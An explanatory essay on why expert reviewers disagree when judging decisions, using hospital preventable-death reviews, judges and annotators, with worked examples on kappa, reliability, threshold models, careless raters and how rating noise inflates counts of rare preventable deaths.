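# Telling ambiguous cases from unreliable raters when reviewing the quality of decisions

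## Why reviewers of the same decision disagree

Decision-quality review means judging a decision by what the decision-maker could have known at the time, regardless of how things turned out. Hospitals take this general approach after deaths and injuries, when experienced clinicians read the records and judge whether the care was good enough. Developers of AI systems now similarly ask physicians or other specialists to grade a model's advice. Organisers often give the same case to more than one reviewer, and the reviewers often disagree.

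A split vote can mean that a reviewer got the decision wrong, or that competent reviewers could reach either conclusion. The vote count looks the same in both cases, but they call for opposite responses.

### What reviewers see and what they answer

Reviewers are usually practising clinicians with some training for the task. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) analysed studies in which hospital physicians read the case notes of patients who had died. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017), reviewers read a summary instead. A physician and a nurse each wrote up the record, a third person reconciled the two versions, and the final summary listed everything that staff might have done better, without any judgment on whether the care was appropriate.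 A summary saves time, but whoever condenses the record decides what the reviewers can find in it.

Medical reviewers mostly rate preventability, which is how likely it is that better care would have averted the death or injury. This is close to decision quality but not the same, since a sensible decision can precede a death that another decision would have averted. Kobewka and colleagues reduced the difference by asking only about acts that a group of peers would agree are standard care. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge earlier choices more harshly when the outcome is known, is harder to remove. Their reviewers knew that every patient had died.

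Reviewers also need a standard to judge by. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* (Griffey, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a guideline for reporting studies of medical harm, distinguishes several kinds of review. In an implicit review, reviewers compare the case with their own knowledge and beliefs. In an explicit review, they apply detailed written rules. In a structured implicit review, they keep their own standards, but a form directs them to particular issues. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) acknowledge in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* that explicit rules would be ideal, but medicine is too varied for anyone to write them for most kinds of event. Implicit and structured implicit reviews therefore rely on reviewers' personal standards by design.

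Reviewers answer with a grade. Much of this research uses a six-point scale on which 1 means virtually no evidence, 6 means virtually certain evidence, and 3 and 4 are both "close call", one just under 50–50 and the other just over. Researchers then convert the grade into a verdict using a cut-off, and by convention a 4 or higher is a yes. A 3 and a 4 therefore get opposite verdicts while a 4 and a 6 get the same one, which is one reason Griffey and colleagues warn against collapsing such scales without a clear justification.

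### One discharge and five ways to split on it

In an invented case, a 74-year-old man has spent four days in hospital with pneumonia. His fever has gone, his oxygen saturation is 92 per cent without extra oxygen, he lives alone, and he badly wants to go home. The ward physician discharges him with tablets and arranges a phone call for two days later. He returns before the call, much sicker. Five physicians read the notes and rate, from 1 to 6, how strong the evidence is that the discharge was a poor decision given what the ward physician could have known at the time. Three give a rating below the cut-off of 4, and two give a rating of 4 or higher.

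One of the two critics may have misread the chart and taken the 88 per cent from the day of admission for the reading at discharge. That would be rater error, meaning a verdict that the reviewer would withdraw on a careful second look or that the criteria rule out. Two of the British reviewers in the study by Manaseki-Holland and colleagues called deaths "definitely" preventable but put the chance of prevention at 5 per cent or less, apparently because they had briefly mixed up the scale.

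The remedy is a second look, which *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses to define a labelling error. Four annotators labelled how one sentence bears on another (whether it follows, conflicts or neither) and wrote a reason for each label. A month or more later, they judged all the reasons, including their own. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their reason for it. The test can miss an error when someone misreads a sentence the same way twice. The annotators also saw each other's reasons the second time, so some may have changed their minds because they were persuaded rather than because they had noticed a mistake.

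Alternatively, the two critics may be harsh about everything. A reviewer's stringency is where they place the cut-off, and it makes them harsher or more lenient across all cases. When Forster and colleagues had 30 physicians rate the same case reports, each physician's share of yes verdicts ranged from 7 to 68 per cent. The cases were identical, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap. A second look won't help, because a harsh reviewer will stand by the verdict. A shared cut-off will help if training with worked examples can settle what deserves a 4.

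Reviewers may disagree because the notes are incomplete. Suppose there is no record of whether anyone measured the man's oxygen while he walked. Two physicians assume that nobody did, and three assume that a routine check went unrecorded. All five reason sensibly from different assumptions. One more fact would probably bring them to agree, but it should be one the ward physician could have had. A laboratory result from the next morning would also produce agreement, but the reviewers would then be judging the decision on information that wasn't available when it was made.

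There is some evidence that gaps like this matter. HealthBench is a large collection of AI answers to health questions that physicians grade against written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the odds of a split more than doubled when a question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased. When only the medicine was uncertain, physicians split no more often than usual, since they can still agree that a good answer should admit uncertainty. However, these categories explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

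Even if all five physicians have the same facts, read them correctly and share a standard, they can still split when the case is close. A saturation of 92 per cent is neither alarming nor reassuring, so one physician's overall impression may fall just under the cut-off and another's just over. A case is borderline when its strength is so near the cut-off that small differences in perception change the verdict. A physician who looks again may change their vote without either vote having been a mistake. Averaging over more reviewers would locate the case more precisely, but would not move it further from the cut-off.

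Last, the standard itself may have a gap. Suppose the hospital requires both that patients be safe at home and that staff respect a patient's informed wish to leave, but has never ranked the two. Three reviewers put the man's wish first and two put his safety first. The case is underdetermined, because the facts and the criteria together permit more than one verdict. However carefully the reviewers reread the notes, the split will remain until someone with the authority to do so writes a new criterion.

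Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, conclude that the disagreement they found among expert raters reflects principle rather than measurement error. Three psychiatrists used one calibrated rubric to rate AI answers to invented mental-health messages, and they disagreed most on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the researchers found three coherent outlooks, which put safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context first. This explanation seems plausible, but the evidence is a little weak for so firm a conclusion. The raters also differed in a consistent direction, as they would if one were merely harsher than another, and people who have to explain a quick rating afterwards can usually come up with a principle to justify it.

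### Borderline is not the same as underdetermined

Borderline and underdetermined cases differ in what an evaluator can do about them. In a borderline case, everyone accepts the same scale, but the case falls near the cutoff. Reviewers of an underdetermined case don't share a scale, and each may be quite sure of their verdict.

The raw grades sometimes show whether a split vote reflects a close call. Grades of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 look like one. Grades of 1, 2, 2, 5 and 6 produce the same 3-to-2 vote, but nobody on that panel thought the decision was close. Such a wide spread can come from real differences in judgment, but also from a misread chart or a missing fact.

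Another check is to change the facts slightly and see whether the disagreement remains. If the man's saturation had been 95 per cent, the disagreement over his borderline reading would probably have disappeared, but reviewers could easily still have disagreed about whether his wish outranks his doctor's worry.

If the criterion is a vague phrase such as "safe at home", a patient who neither clearly meets nor clearly fails it is a borderline case, and the criterion may also permit either verdict. Sometimes the question itself is unclear. Griffey and colleagues note that "preventable" can mean preventable in theory, under ideal conditions or in the actual circumstances. If the form doesn't specify which, reviewers can answer different questions and all be correct.

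### Kappa, on one small table

Any of the five explanations could account for a single split vote, so researchers look at many cases at once. The most familiar measure of agreement between reviewers is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose reviewers A and B judge the same 100 discharges.

| | B: poor decision | B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: poor decision** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
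| **A: acceptable** | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 65 = 80 cases. Some of that agreement would occur even if neither had opened the notes. If A handed out "poor" 20 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, both at random, they would agree on "poor" in 0.20 × 0.30 = 6 per cent of cases and on "acceptable" in 0.80 × 0.70 = 56 per cent, or 62 per cent altogether. With $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for chance agreement, *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula as

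$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} \approx 0.47.$$

A and B achieved a little under half of the agreement available beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance. In the table, B was harsher than A in 15 of the 20 disagreements, a pattern that kappa doesn't capture. A difference in strictness produces this kind of pattern, whereas careless mistakes would tend to go in both directions.

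Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. Suppose A flags only 10 discharges and B 14, with 2 in common. They still agree on 80 cases out of 100, but kappa drops to about 0.06. Critics call results like this paradoxical. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that two experts may both pass most cases because most cases really are fine, yet kappa discounts that agreement as luck. The low figure seems fair in this example, since the two reviewers rarely flag the same discharge. But kappas from batches with very different shares of bad decisions shouldn't be compared.

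Agreement doesn't prove a verdict correct, because reviewers can all misinterpret the concept in the same way (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026, *Data Annotation as Measurement*).

### Three sources of variation, and the word "noise"

Kappa in this form works on verdicts. Reliability usually works on the grades themselves, and it is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between cases, from 0 to 1. To estimate it, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues split the variation into three parts:

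$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{case}}}{V_{\text{case}} + V_{\text{reviewer}} + V_{\text{residual}}}$$

The case part of the variation comes from some deaths looking more preventable than others to the average reviewer. The reviewer part comes from some reviewers being stricter than others, and the residual is the rest. If the three parts are 3, 1 and 6, the reliability of a single rating is 3/10, or 0.3. Estimates for deaths in hospital were around a quarter. A low figure isn't necessarily the reviewers' fault, because reliability also depends on how much the cases differ. If the same reviewers rate a batch of very similar cases, the case part shrinks and reliability falls, even though they are no worse at reviewing.

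*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, gives these parts more memorable names. It defines noise as unwanted variability in judgments. Level noise, the reviewer part, is the difference between reviewers' average verdicts. Pattern noise is the difference in how reviewers respond to particular cases. For example, a physician may be lenient in general but strict about patients who live alone. Occasion noise is variation in one reviewer's verdicts on the same case at different times. strategy+business' review of the book, *How noisy is your company*, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

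Papers define pattern noise slightly differently. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, follow the book and class occasion noise as a type of pattern noise, alongside a "stable" type. Borgohain and Mariathas separate the two and use "pattern noise" only for the systematic part, which is more convenient for asking whether a reviewer would give the same verdict again.

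The residual contains both pattern noise and changes in a reviewer's judgment from one reading to the next. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues could not separate the two because no reviewer read the same notes twice, and Borgohain and Mariathas had the same problem with HealthBench. This matters because, of the five explanations for the discharge vote, only stringency is measured separately. A misread chart, a private guess about a missing fact, indecision over a close call, and a settled conviction that the patient's wish comes first all fall into the residual. The conviction is pattern noise by the definition above, and a physician who holds it would vote the same way next month.

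"Noise" is the right word for that conviction only if there is a correct answer. In McKinsey Quarterly's interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gives the example of two doctors who make different diagnoses, at least one of which must be wrong. That is usually true of diagnoses, since the patient either has the disease or doesn't. It isn't true of the discharge if the hospital's own criteria allow both verdicts.

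### Blaming the reviewer, excusing the reviewer

People who run reviews can wrongly blame reviewers for disagreement that comes from hard cases. Harvey and colleagues cite research by Zhang and others (2025), which found that managers of data-labelling projects often treated low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Disagreement on that scale more likely pointed to unclear instructions or insufficient data. Blaming the annotators is unfair, and it leaves the instructions as unclear as before. If the manager keeps only the annotators who happen to agree, agreement rises but the verdicts don't improve.

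Calling cases hard can excuse careless reviewers. All 500 items that Weber-Genzel and colleagues used came from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed. On a second look, about one label in seven was no longer defended by anyone who had given it, so legitimate differences in reading did not explain all the disagreement. The items were sentence pairs, which are much quicker to judge than a hospital record, so the figure is not an estimate of how often physicians make mistakes.

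## Why disagreement gathers near the cut-off

A split vote is easier to interpret when the evaluator knows how close the case was to the cut-off, because careful reviewers often split on close cases and almost never on clear ones. A small model shows how large this difference is.

### One impression and one cut-off

Return to the pneumonia patient, and suppose the evidence that his discharge was a poor decision has a definite strength, $s$, on the six-point scale. A physician who reads the notes doesn't perceive $s$ exactly. Their impression is $s$ plus a random error, which may push it up or down. The errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, and the spread, $d$, is their standard deviation, so about two impressions in three land within one spread of the true strength. The physician says yes, the decision was poor, if the impression lies above the cut-off, $c$. Here $c$ is 3.5, since a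 3 counts as a no and a 4 as a yes. The chance of a yes is then

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{s - c}{d}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Two reviewers disagree if one says yes and the other no. This can happen in two ways, each with probability $p(1-p)$, so the chance of disagreement is $2p(1-p)$.

Let $d$ be half a grade. At a strength of 3.5, the cut-off, each physician is as likely to say yes as no, so two of them disagree 50 per cent of the time. At a strength of 4, one spread above the cut-off, each says yes 84 per cent of the time, and they disagree 2 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 27 per cent of the time. Disagreement falls to 4.4 per cent at a strength of 4.5 and to 0.3 per cent at 5. It falls in the same way below the cut-off.

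The two physicians share a standard and perceive every case with the same precision, yet a manager who sent them only cases of strength 3.5 would see them agree no more than half the time.

The model accounts for skill through $d$. If two novices have a spread of a whole grade, a case of strength 4.5 is only one spread from their cut-off, and they disagree on it 27 per cent of the time instead of 4.4 per cent. The same case can therefore be borderline for novices but clear for experts.

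In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) fitted a model of this kind to Canada's Federal Court, where people refused refugee status by the government can appeal. Each judge has a threshold, which determines how lenient they are, and an error spread, which determines how consistent they are. Approval rates alone can't separate the two, because a judge who approves exactly the deserving claims can have the same approval rate as one who approves claims at random. Norris instead used the court's two stages, in which one judge decides whether a claimant has an arguable case and, if so, a second judge holds a full hearing. If two first-stage judges let through the same share of claimants, the one whose claimants do better at the hearing has the smaller error spread.

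By this method, judges with equal approval rates disagreed on 13 per cent of claims. Because approvals were rare, an equally strict colleague would have rejected 58 per cent of the average judge's approvals. Judges became more consistent with experience, especially in their first year, and heavy caseloads made less experienced judges less consistent. In a later version of *Judicial Errors*, Norris estimated that judges disagree on at least 17 per cent of appeals.

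Norris thinks most of the inconsistency comes from errors of observation, not from different ideologies or readings of the law, but calls the evidence for this only suggestive. The model can't settle this, because any random variation in a judge's verdicts would look like an error of observation.

In *Vagueness*, the philosopher Max Black (1937) described the border of a vague word by how consistently people apply it to each object in a series. This "consistency profile" is high among the clear examples and falls towards the border, much as $p$ does in the model. Black attributed the variation to the word itself, whereas in the model it comes from people misperceiving a sharp cut-off. Black would have rejected the testimony of any observer who claimed to have found the exact dividing point. The two accounts predict much the same votes, so the shape of the curve is not evidence that an exact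 cut-off exists.

### Adding careless reviewers

If reviewers answer at random 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because they are tired or have opened the wrong file, the chance of a yes becomes $0.9p + 0.05$, and the disagreement changes as follows.

| Distance from the cut-off | Attentive reviewers disagree | Reviewers who answer at random 10% of the time disagree |
|---|---|---|
| At the cut-off | 50% | 50% |
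| One spread | 27% | 31% |
| Two spreads | 4.4% | 13% |
| Three spreads | 0.3% | 10% |

Carelessness doesn't change the rate of disagreement at the cut-off, where attentive reviewers already disagree half the time. Three spreads away, where cases are clear, it raises the rate about 36-fold, and 98 per cent of the careless panel's splits involve at least one random answer. At the cut-off, 19 per cent of splits do, the same share as among pairs who agree, so a split there is not evidence of carelessness.

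Evaluators can interpret a disagreement by looking at how close the case is to the cut-off. Disagreement on a clear case suggests rater error, but even good reviewers can be expected to disagree on cases near the cut-off.

The overall rate of disagreement is not a reliable sign of careless reviewing, because it also depends on how many cases lie near the cut-off. Suppose 25 per cent of a batch lies at the cut-off, and 20, 25 and 30 per cent lie one, two and three spreads away. Attentive reviewers will disagree on 19 per cent of these cases, and careless reviewers will disagree on the same percentage of an easier batch, in which those shares are 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. Clear cases distinguish the two panels quickly. If two reviewers both judge 50 cases that lie three spreads away, careless ones will disagree on about five, and attentive ones will most likely disagree on none.

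Clear cases also help to distinguish carelessness from poor discrimination. Reviewers with a large $d$ disagree over a wider zone around the cut-off, but their disagreement still disappears if the cases are clear enough. Carelessness keeps disagreement at about 10 per cent or more, however extreme the case.

The test needs clear cases on both sides of the cut-off, because some careless reviewers tick "acceptable" without reading. If both reviewers in a pair do that 10 per cent of the time, they will disagree on about 18 per cent of the clearly poor decisions and on almost none of the clearly acceptable ones. In a hospital where most care is acceptable, a sample of ordinary cases would hardly reveal these careless reviewers.

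Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2010), in *Some Empirical Evidence for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset*, found signs of both close cases and careless raters in votes on 800 pairs of sentences. Paid online workers judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, giving two sets of ten votes per pair. The researchers couldn't explain the vote counts by assuming only clear yeses and clear noes, even when they allowed workers to differ in ability. They could explain the counts by assuming that about 20 per cent of the pairs were of a third kind, on which workers voted yes 55 per cent of the time.

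They then looked at votes that other researchers had collected on the same items from a different, lower-paid pool of workers, who did worse on the clear items. The votes fitted the earlier estimates of how many items were hard, and how hard, if about one worker in five was "lazy" and said yes 74 per cent of the time, whatever the item. Those estimates came from the first pool, which strengthens the diagnosis of laziness in the second. However, the lazy-worker model only just passed the test of fit, and pay may not have been the only difference between the pools. Even the better workers got 10 to 20 per cent of votes on clear items wrong, so 0.3 per cent is too strict a benchmark for amateurs.

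A split on a clear case doesn't prove carelessness either. One reviewer may have lacked a page of the record. Or the case may be underdetermined, in which case the model doesn't apply, because it assumes that everyone places the case on the same scale. If two physicians disagree about whether the patient's wish to go home outranks his safety, there is no single $s$ for them to perceive. One may judge the decision very poor and the other perfectly good. Before calling a case clear, an evaluator should therefore know both that the facts are extreme and that the criteria settle it.

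### Reviewers who cut in different places

Reviewers who differ only in stringency rank cases in the same order but draw the line at different points in that order. Suppose a harsh physician grades five discharges 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and a mild colleague grades them 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. They agree completely on which decisions were worse. But if a grade of 4 or higher counts as a bad decision, the harsh physician condemns four of the discharges and the mild one condemns one, so they give opposite verdicts on three of the five.

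Without errors of perception, the mild physician would never condemn a decision that the harsh one had passed, but with errors this sometimes happens. If their cut-offs are one spread apart, they will split on a case halfway between them 57 per cent of the time, and the harsh physician will be the one condemning the decision in about five of every six splits. Two reviewers with the same chance of condemning such a case would split at most half the time in the long run, so a higher rate is evidence that their chances differ. Differences in stringency rarely split the pair on clear cases, which lie well above or well below both cut-offs.

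Real reviewers rarely differ only in how strict they are. Economists who study courts have often assumed that a stricter judge is stricter in every case, which they call monotonicity. Henrik Sigstad tested this on more than 2,900 cases that several judges had decided together, in courts including the US Supreme Court and appeal courts in Norway and São Paulo. In *Are strict judges always strict?* (BI Norwegian Business School, 2026), Sigstad reports that the assumption failed in up to half of the cases on which judges disagreed. The judges who voted for the tougher outcome were still stricter on average than those who didn't.

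Sigstad suggests that a judge may be tough on drug offences and lenient on white-collar crime, which would be pattern noise. But errors of perception could produce the same reversals. When two judges have nearly the same cut-off, chance alone will put the milder one on the tougher side in almost half of their disagreements. Judges on a panel also influence each other, as Norris points out, so their votes aren't independent.

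An older experiment avoided that difficulty. In 1974, as Norris recounts, Partridge and Eldridge gave 50 American district judges identical case files and asked what sentence they would pass. The sentences varied widely, but little of the variation came from judges who were consistently harsh or lenient. The cases were hypothetical, which may have affected how much care the judges took. If the result carries over to medical review, giving every reviewer the same cut-off would leave most of the disagreement in place. This probably varies between panels, since the physicians studied by Forster and colleagues clearly differed in how strict they were.

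### Measuring strength without using the same votes

The clear-case test depends on knowing which cases are clear without relying on the votes. Suppose a case counts as clear if nearly everyone gave the same verdict and as borderline if the panel split down the middle. A plot of disagreement against strength will then show an inverted U, low at both ends and high in the middle, whether or not the model is correct.

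With five reviewers, the share of pairs who disagree is 0 if the vote is 5–0, 40 per cent if it is 4–1, and 60 per cent if it is 3–2. This is true of any five votes, so five people who tossed coins instead of reading the notes would produce the same curve. With two reviewers the link is even more direct, because a case is in the middle if and only if they disagreed. Grades have a similar problem, since a case can average close to 1 or 6 only if nearly everyone gave it a grade near that end of the scale.

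One remedy is a leave-one-out measure, in which the evaluator estimates the strength of the case from four reviewers' votes and compares that estimate with the fifth reviewer's vote. If everyone votes by coin toss, the fifth says yes half the time whether the others voted 4–0, 2–2 or 0–4, and the false pattern disappears. If the reviewers are responding to the case, the fifth usually agrees with the other four when they are unanimous. The inverted U that Borgohain and Mariathas found in HealthBench remained after this correction, but a measure of how well it fitted the data fell from 8.3 to 3.0 per cent.

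Leave-one-out still misplaces some cases. Four reviewers will agree by chance on about one in eight cases that lie exactly at the cut-off. The evaluator would then classify such a case as clear and might hold a careful fifth reviewer's dissent against them. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), estimated how serious this can be by assuming that annotators always agree on easy items and choose at random on hard ones. If two annotators agree on 900 items out of 1,000, the 100 disagreements imply that roughly another 100 hard items are among the agreements, and at 95 per cent confidence there could be up to 125. Unanimity among five annotators is a much safer sign that an item is easy, because five random choices match only about 6 per cent of the time.

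It is better to measure the strength of cases independently of the reviewers being tested. Norris used the second judge's decision. A hospital could ask a separate panel to grade some of the cases, or write test cases whose facts put them far from the cut-off, such as a patient discharged with an oxygen saturation of 80 per cent and no follow-up. The evaluator knows why a written case is clear, but written cases may be easier to spot, and reviewers who recognise a test may read more carefully than usual. Latent class models instead estimate the hidden categories and the reviewers' error rates together.

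### When the cases are all alike

Reliability falls when the cases are alike, and the model shows by how much. If everyone has the same cut-off, the reliability of the underlying impressions is

$$\frac{V_s}{V_s + d^2}$$

where $V_s$ is the variance of the cases' true strengths. Suppose the standard deviation of those strengths is twice the reviewers' spread. Reliability is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If the same reviewers, with the same $d$, receive a batch in which the strengths vary only half as much as their errors, it is 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2.

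A 2018 study of 25 grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had already funded put the reliability of reviewers' scores at zero, and other writers took this as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) examined scores for the full range of applications instead. The reliability of one reviewer's score was 0.34 for 2,076 applications to the same agency, and 0.37 for 72 applications to a programme reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Averaging three reviewers' scores raised these figures to 0.61 and 0.64. In both sets, the estimates fell to zero when the researchers kept only the best proposals, fewer than about 70 per cent of the total.

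The 70 per cent figure probably exaggerates the problem for batches that are narrow for other reasons. Erosheva and colleagues chose the best proposals by the average of the same scores whose reliability they were estimating. Even identical proposals would get somewhat different averages by chance, so the method attributes only variation beyond that to differences between proposals. Selecting on the averages removes some of the chance variation along with the real differences, which lowers the estimate further. Their main point still holds, and they advise against estimating reliability from a restricted range. They also warn that with only two or three reviewers per proposal, common methods can estimate reliability as exactly zero when it is actually higher.

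Kappa has the same weakness. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman assumed that annotators agree on easy items and toss a coin on hard ones. They showed that kappa then estimates the share of easy items, provided that yes and no are equally common in both groups. A kappa of 0.8 would mean that a fifth of the items were hard, even though nobody had made a mistake on an easy one. Real reviewers do make mistakes on easy items, and the researchers noted that a model for a large pool of annotators would need to allow for such random errors.

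In *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997), geriatricians and geriatric nurse practitioners read the records of 313 frail older adults at eight sites of one care programme, and 180 of the records were each read by two reviewers. They rated the patients' outcomes and the process of care, meaning how well staff had managed the patient. Five outcome measures had a reliability above 0.40, but no process measure did. The researchers said this was because reviewers couldn't differentiate among the cases on the quality of management, and because individual reviewers and the two professions had systematic biases.

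The inability to differentiate could mean that staff in the programme managed most patients about equally well, or that the reviewers missed real differences. The researchers seem to have suspected the latter, since they recommended more structured assessments to bring out "true differences in patient management". They also recommended putting more emphasis on outcomes. That would raise the coefficient, but it's a bad idea when reviewing decision quality, because the reviewers would be agreeing more about how patients fared than about how good the decisions were.

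An evaluator can test the two explanations by adding some cases of known and very different quality to the batch. If reviewers clearly distinguish the added cases but give the ordinary ones nearly identical grades, the ordinary cases were probably alike, at least at the level of detail that the reviewers can perceive. If they can't distinguish even the added cases, the first remedy to try is more training or a better form. Publishing the error variance in grade points alongside the reliability also lets readers see whether reviewers in a low-reliability batch were less precise than those in another.

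## What medical preventability ratings show

Reviewers think that better care would have saved only a few of the patients who die in hospital. A batch of hospital deaths therefore has many clearly unpreventable deaths and hardly any clearly preventable ones. Reliability can then be low even if the reviewers are careful, and a few stray ratings can change the result a great deal.

### The same 111 deaths, studied twice

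According to *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (2020), the usual estimate is 44,000 to 98,000 preventable deaths a year in US hospitals. The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, popularised these figures. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* checked the studies behind them and found that nobody had formally assessed how reliable the preventability judgments were.

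In Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer's *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (2001), physicians wrote 383 reviews of 111 patients who had died in seven US veterans' hospitals. They judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7 per cent of the deaths, but rated only 6 per cent "probably or definitely preventable", according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. Both figures come from the same ratings, with cut-offs of 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, according to *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2019). Moving the cut-off by one grade nearly quadrupled the share of deaths counted as preventable.

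Hayward and Hofer then adjusted for the unreliability of the ratings and excluded patients who would probably have died within three months anyway. Kobewka and colleagues note that the share of preventable deaths fell drastically. KFF Health News gives the study's national estimate as 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year.

In 2016, Hofer, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues analysed the same 383 reviews again, along with the reviewers' percentage estimates of the chance that optimal care would have prevented each death. The US half of their paper therefore does not independently confirm the 2001 study. The British half adds new deaths. In it, 22 hospital consultants wrote 653 reviews of 191 patients over 65 who had been admitted with respiratory complaints.

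Most of the information about disagreement in the US data also comes from a small number of deaths, because 49 of the 111 had a single review and 14 had twelve or more.

### How the variation divides

In both countries, reviewers rated whether the death was preventable on a five-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely not", then gave a percentage. The 2016 paper divides the variation in their answers as follows.

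| Ratings | Differences between cases | Differences between reviewers | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, five-point scale | 27% | 14% | 58% |
| UK, percentage | 27% | 9% | 64% |
| US, five-point scale | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| US, percentage | 22% | 7% | 71% |

The first column is also the reliability of a single review, which is about 0.25. The second column measures stringency and is smaller than one might expect. If training gave every British reviewer the same cut-off on the five-point scale, the reviewer part would disappear and reliability would rise only from 0.27 to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.58), or about 0.32. Stringency mattered much more among the physicians Forster and colleagues studied.

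Reviewers seem to differ less in stringency when they give a percentage than when they choose a category. One likely reason is that words like "probably" mean different things to different people. The British reviewers varied considerably in the percentages they matched with each category. But the margins of error for the reviewers' share of the variance overlap, and a larger residual kept reliability from improving.

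The residual, which mixes occasion noise and pattern noise, is the largest part in every row of the table. If the British reviewers rated the same notes again much later, the reliability between their earlier and later ratings could be anywhere from about 0.41, if the residual were all occasion noise, to 1, if it were all pattern noise. The lower figure is the sum of the case and reviewer parts.

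The training was meant to remove disagreements that came from misunderstanding the form or overlooking part of the record. If it worked, much of the remaining disagreement would be a matter of opinion. But nobody measured whether it worked, and two British reviewers still mixed up the scale.

Averaging several reviews reduces both kinds of noise. If one review has reliability $r$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ independent reviews:

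$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.25$, twelve reviews give a reliability of 3/3.75 = 0.8, the level Manaseki-Holland and colleagues had in mind for a decision about an individual death. Reaching 0.9 would take 27 reviews. In the 2019 review, nine studies reported reliability for preventable deaths, and the median was somewhat higher, at 0.33, with a range of 0.10 to 0.50. For high-stakes decisions, the review recommends 8 to 17 reviews per case when reliability is 0.35. Most US estimates have relied on one to three reviews per case.

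The formula treats every difference between reviewers as error, which is reasonable for a borderline case. But if a case is underdetermined, and six reviewers would always say 10 per cent and six would always say 80, their average of 45 per cent is precise but doesn't match any reviewer's view.

### Why unreliable ratings overcount rare events

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 deaths are preventable, meaning that a very large panel would rate them so on average. A reviewer who misses a quarter of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will report 64 preventable deaths, of which 15 are real and 49 are false. That is more than three times the true number. The reviewer overcounts, despite being five times as likely to misjudge a preventable death as an unpreventable one, because there are 49 times as many unpreventable deaths.

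The same thing happens with grades. Random error spreads ratings out, so more of them cross a cut-off far from the average case. Suppose the true strengths of the cases follow a bell curve and the cut-off lies two standard deviations above the average, so that 2.3 per cent of deaths are truly above it. With a reliability of 0.25, the ratings have twice the standard deviation of the true strengths, so the cut-off is only one standard deviation of the ratings above the average rating.

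| Reviews averaged for each death | Reliability | Deaths above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 7.9% |
| 12 | 0.80 | 3.7% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 2.3% |

How much rating noise inflates the count depends on how rare preventable deaths are. If half of all deaths were preventable, noise would move as many deaths above the cut-off as below it, and the count would be about right. If most were preventable, noise would make the count too low.

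Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) simulated the effect using data from studies of preventable deaths. In their example, the average of three reviews has a reliability of about 0.45, and majority voting overestimates the rate of preventable deaths by 50 to 100 per cent compared with a panel of, say, 50 reviewers per case. They warn of substantial overestimates whenever the true rate is below 20 per cent. Similarly, in the bell-curve model, a true rate of 10 per cent would appear as nearly 20 per cent at that reliability.

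This weakens one defence of the early estimates. A commentary from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) pointed out that Hayward and Hofer's unadjusted 6 per cent was close to the 8 per cent in an earlier study, and that two studies rarely agree so well. But if both used similarly unreliable reviews and a similar cut-off, they would overcount by similar amounts. The commentary also suggested that many reviewers had at least an unconscious wish to show that medicine was safer than people claimed. Averaging more reviews would not remove a shared bias like that.

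In 2016, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues used a statistical model to remove noise from reviewers' ratings of whether deaths were preventable. In the raw data, reviewers in each country rated the death "probably" or "definitely" preventable in about 9 per cent of reviews. After the adjustment, fewer than 1 per cent of deaths were in those categories. For British deaths, the median estimated chance of prevention rose only from 10 to 11 per cent, but the range for the middle half of deaths narrowed from between 3 and 28 per cent to between 7 and 18 per cent.

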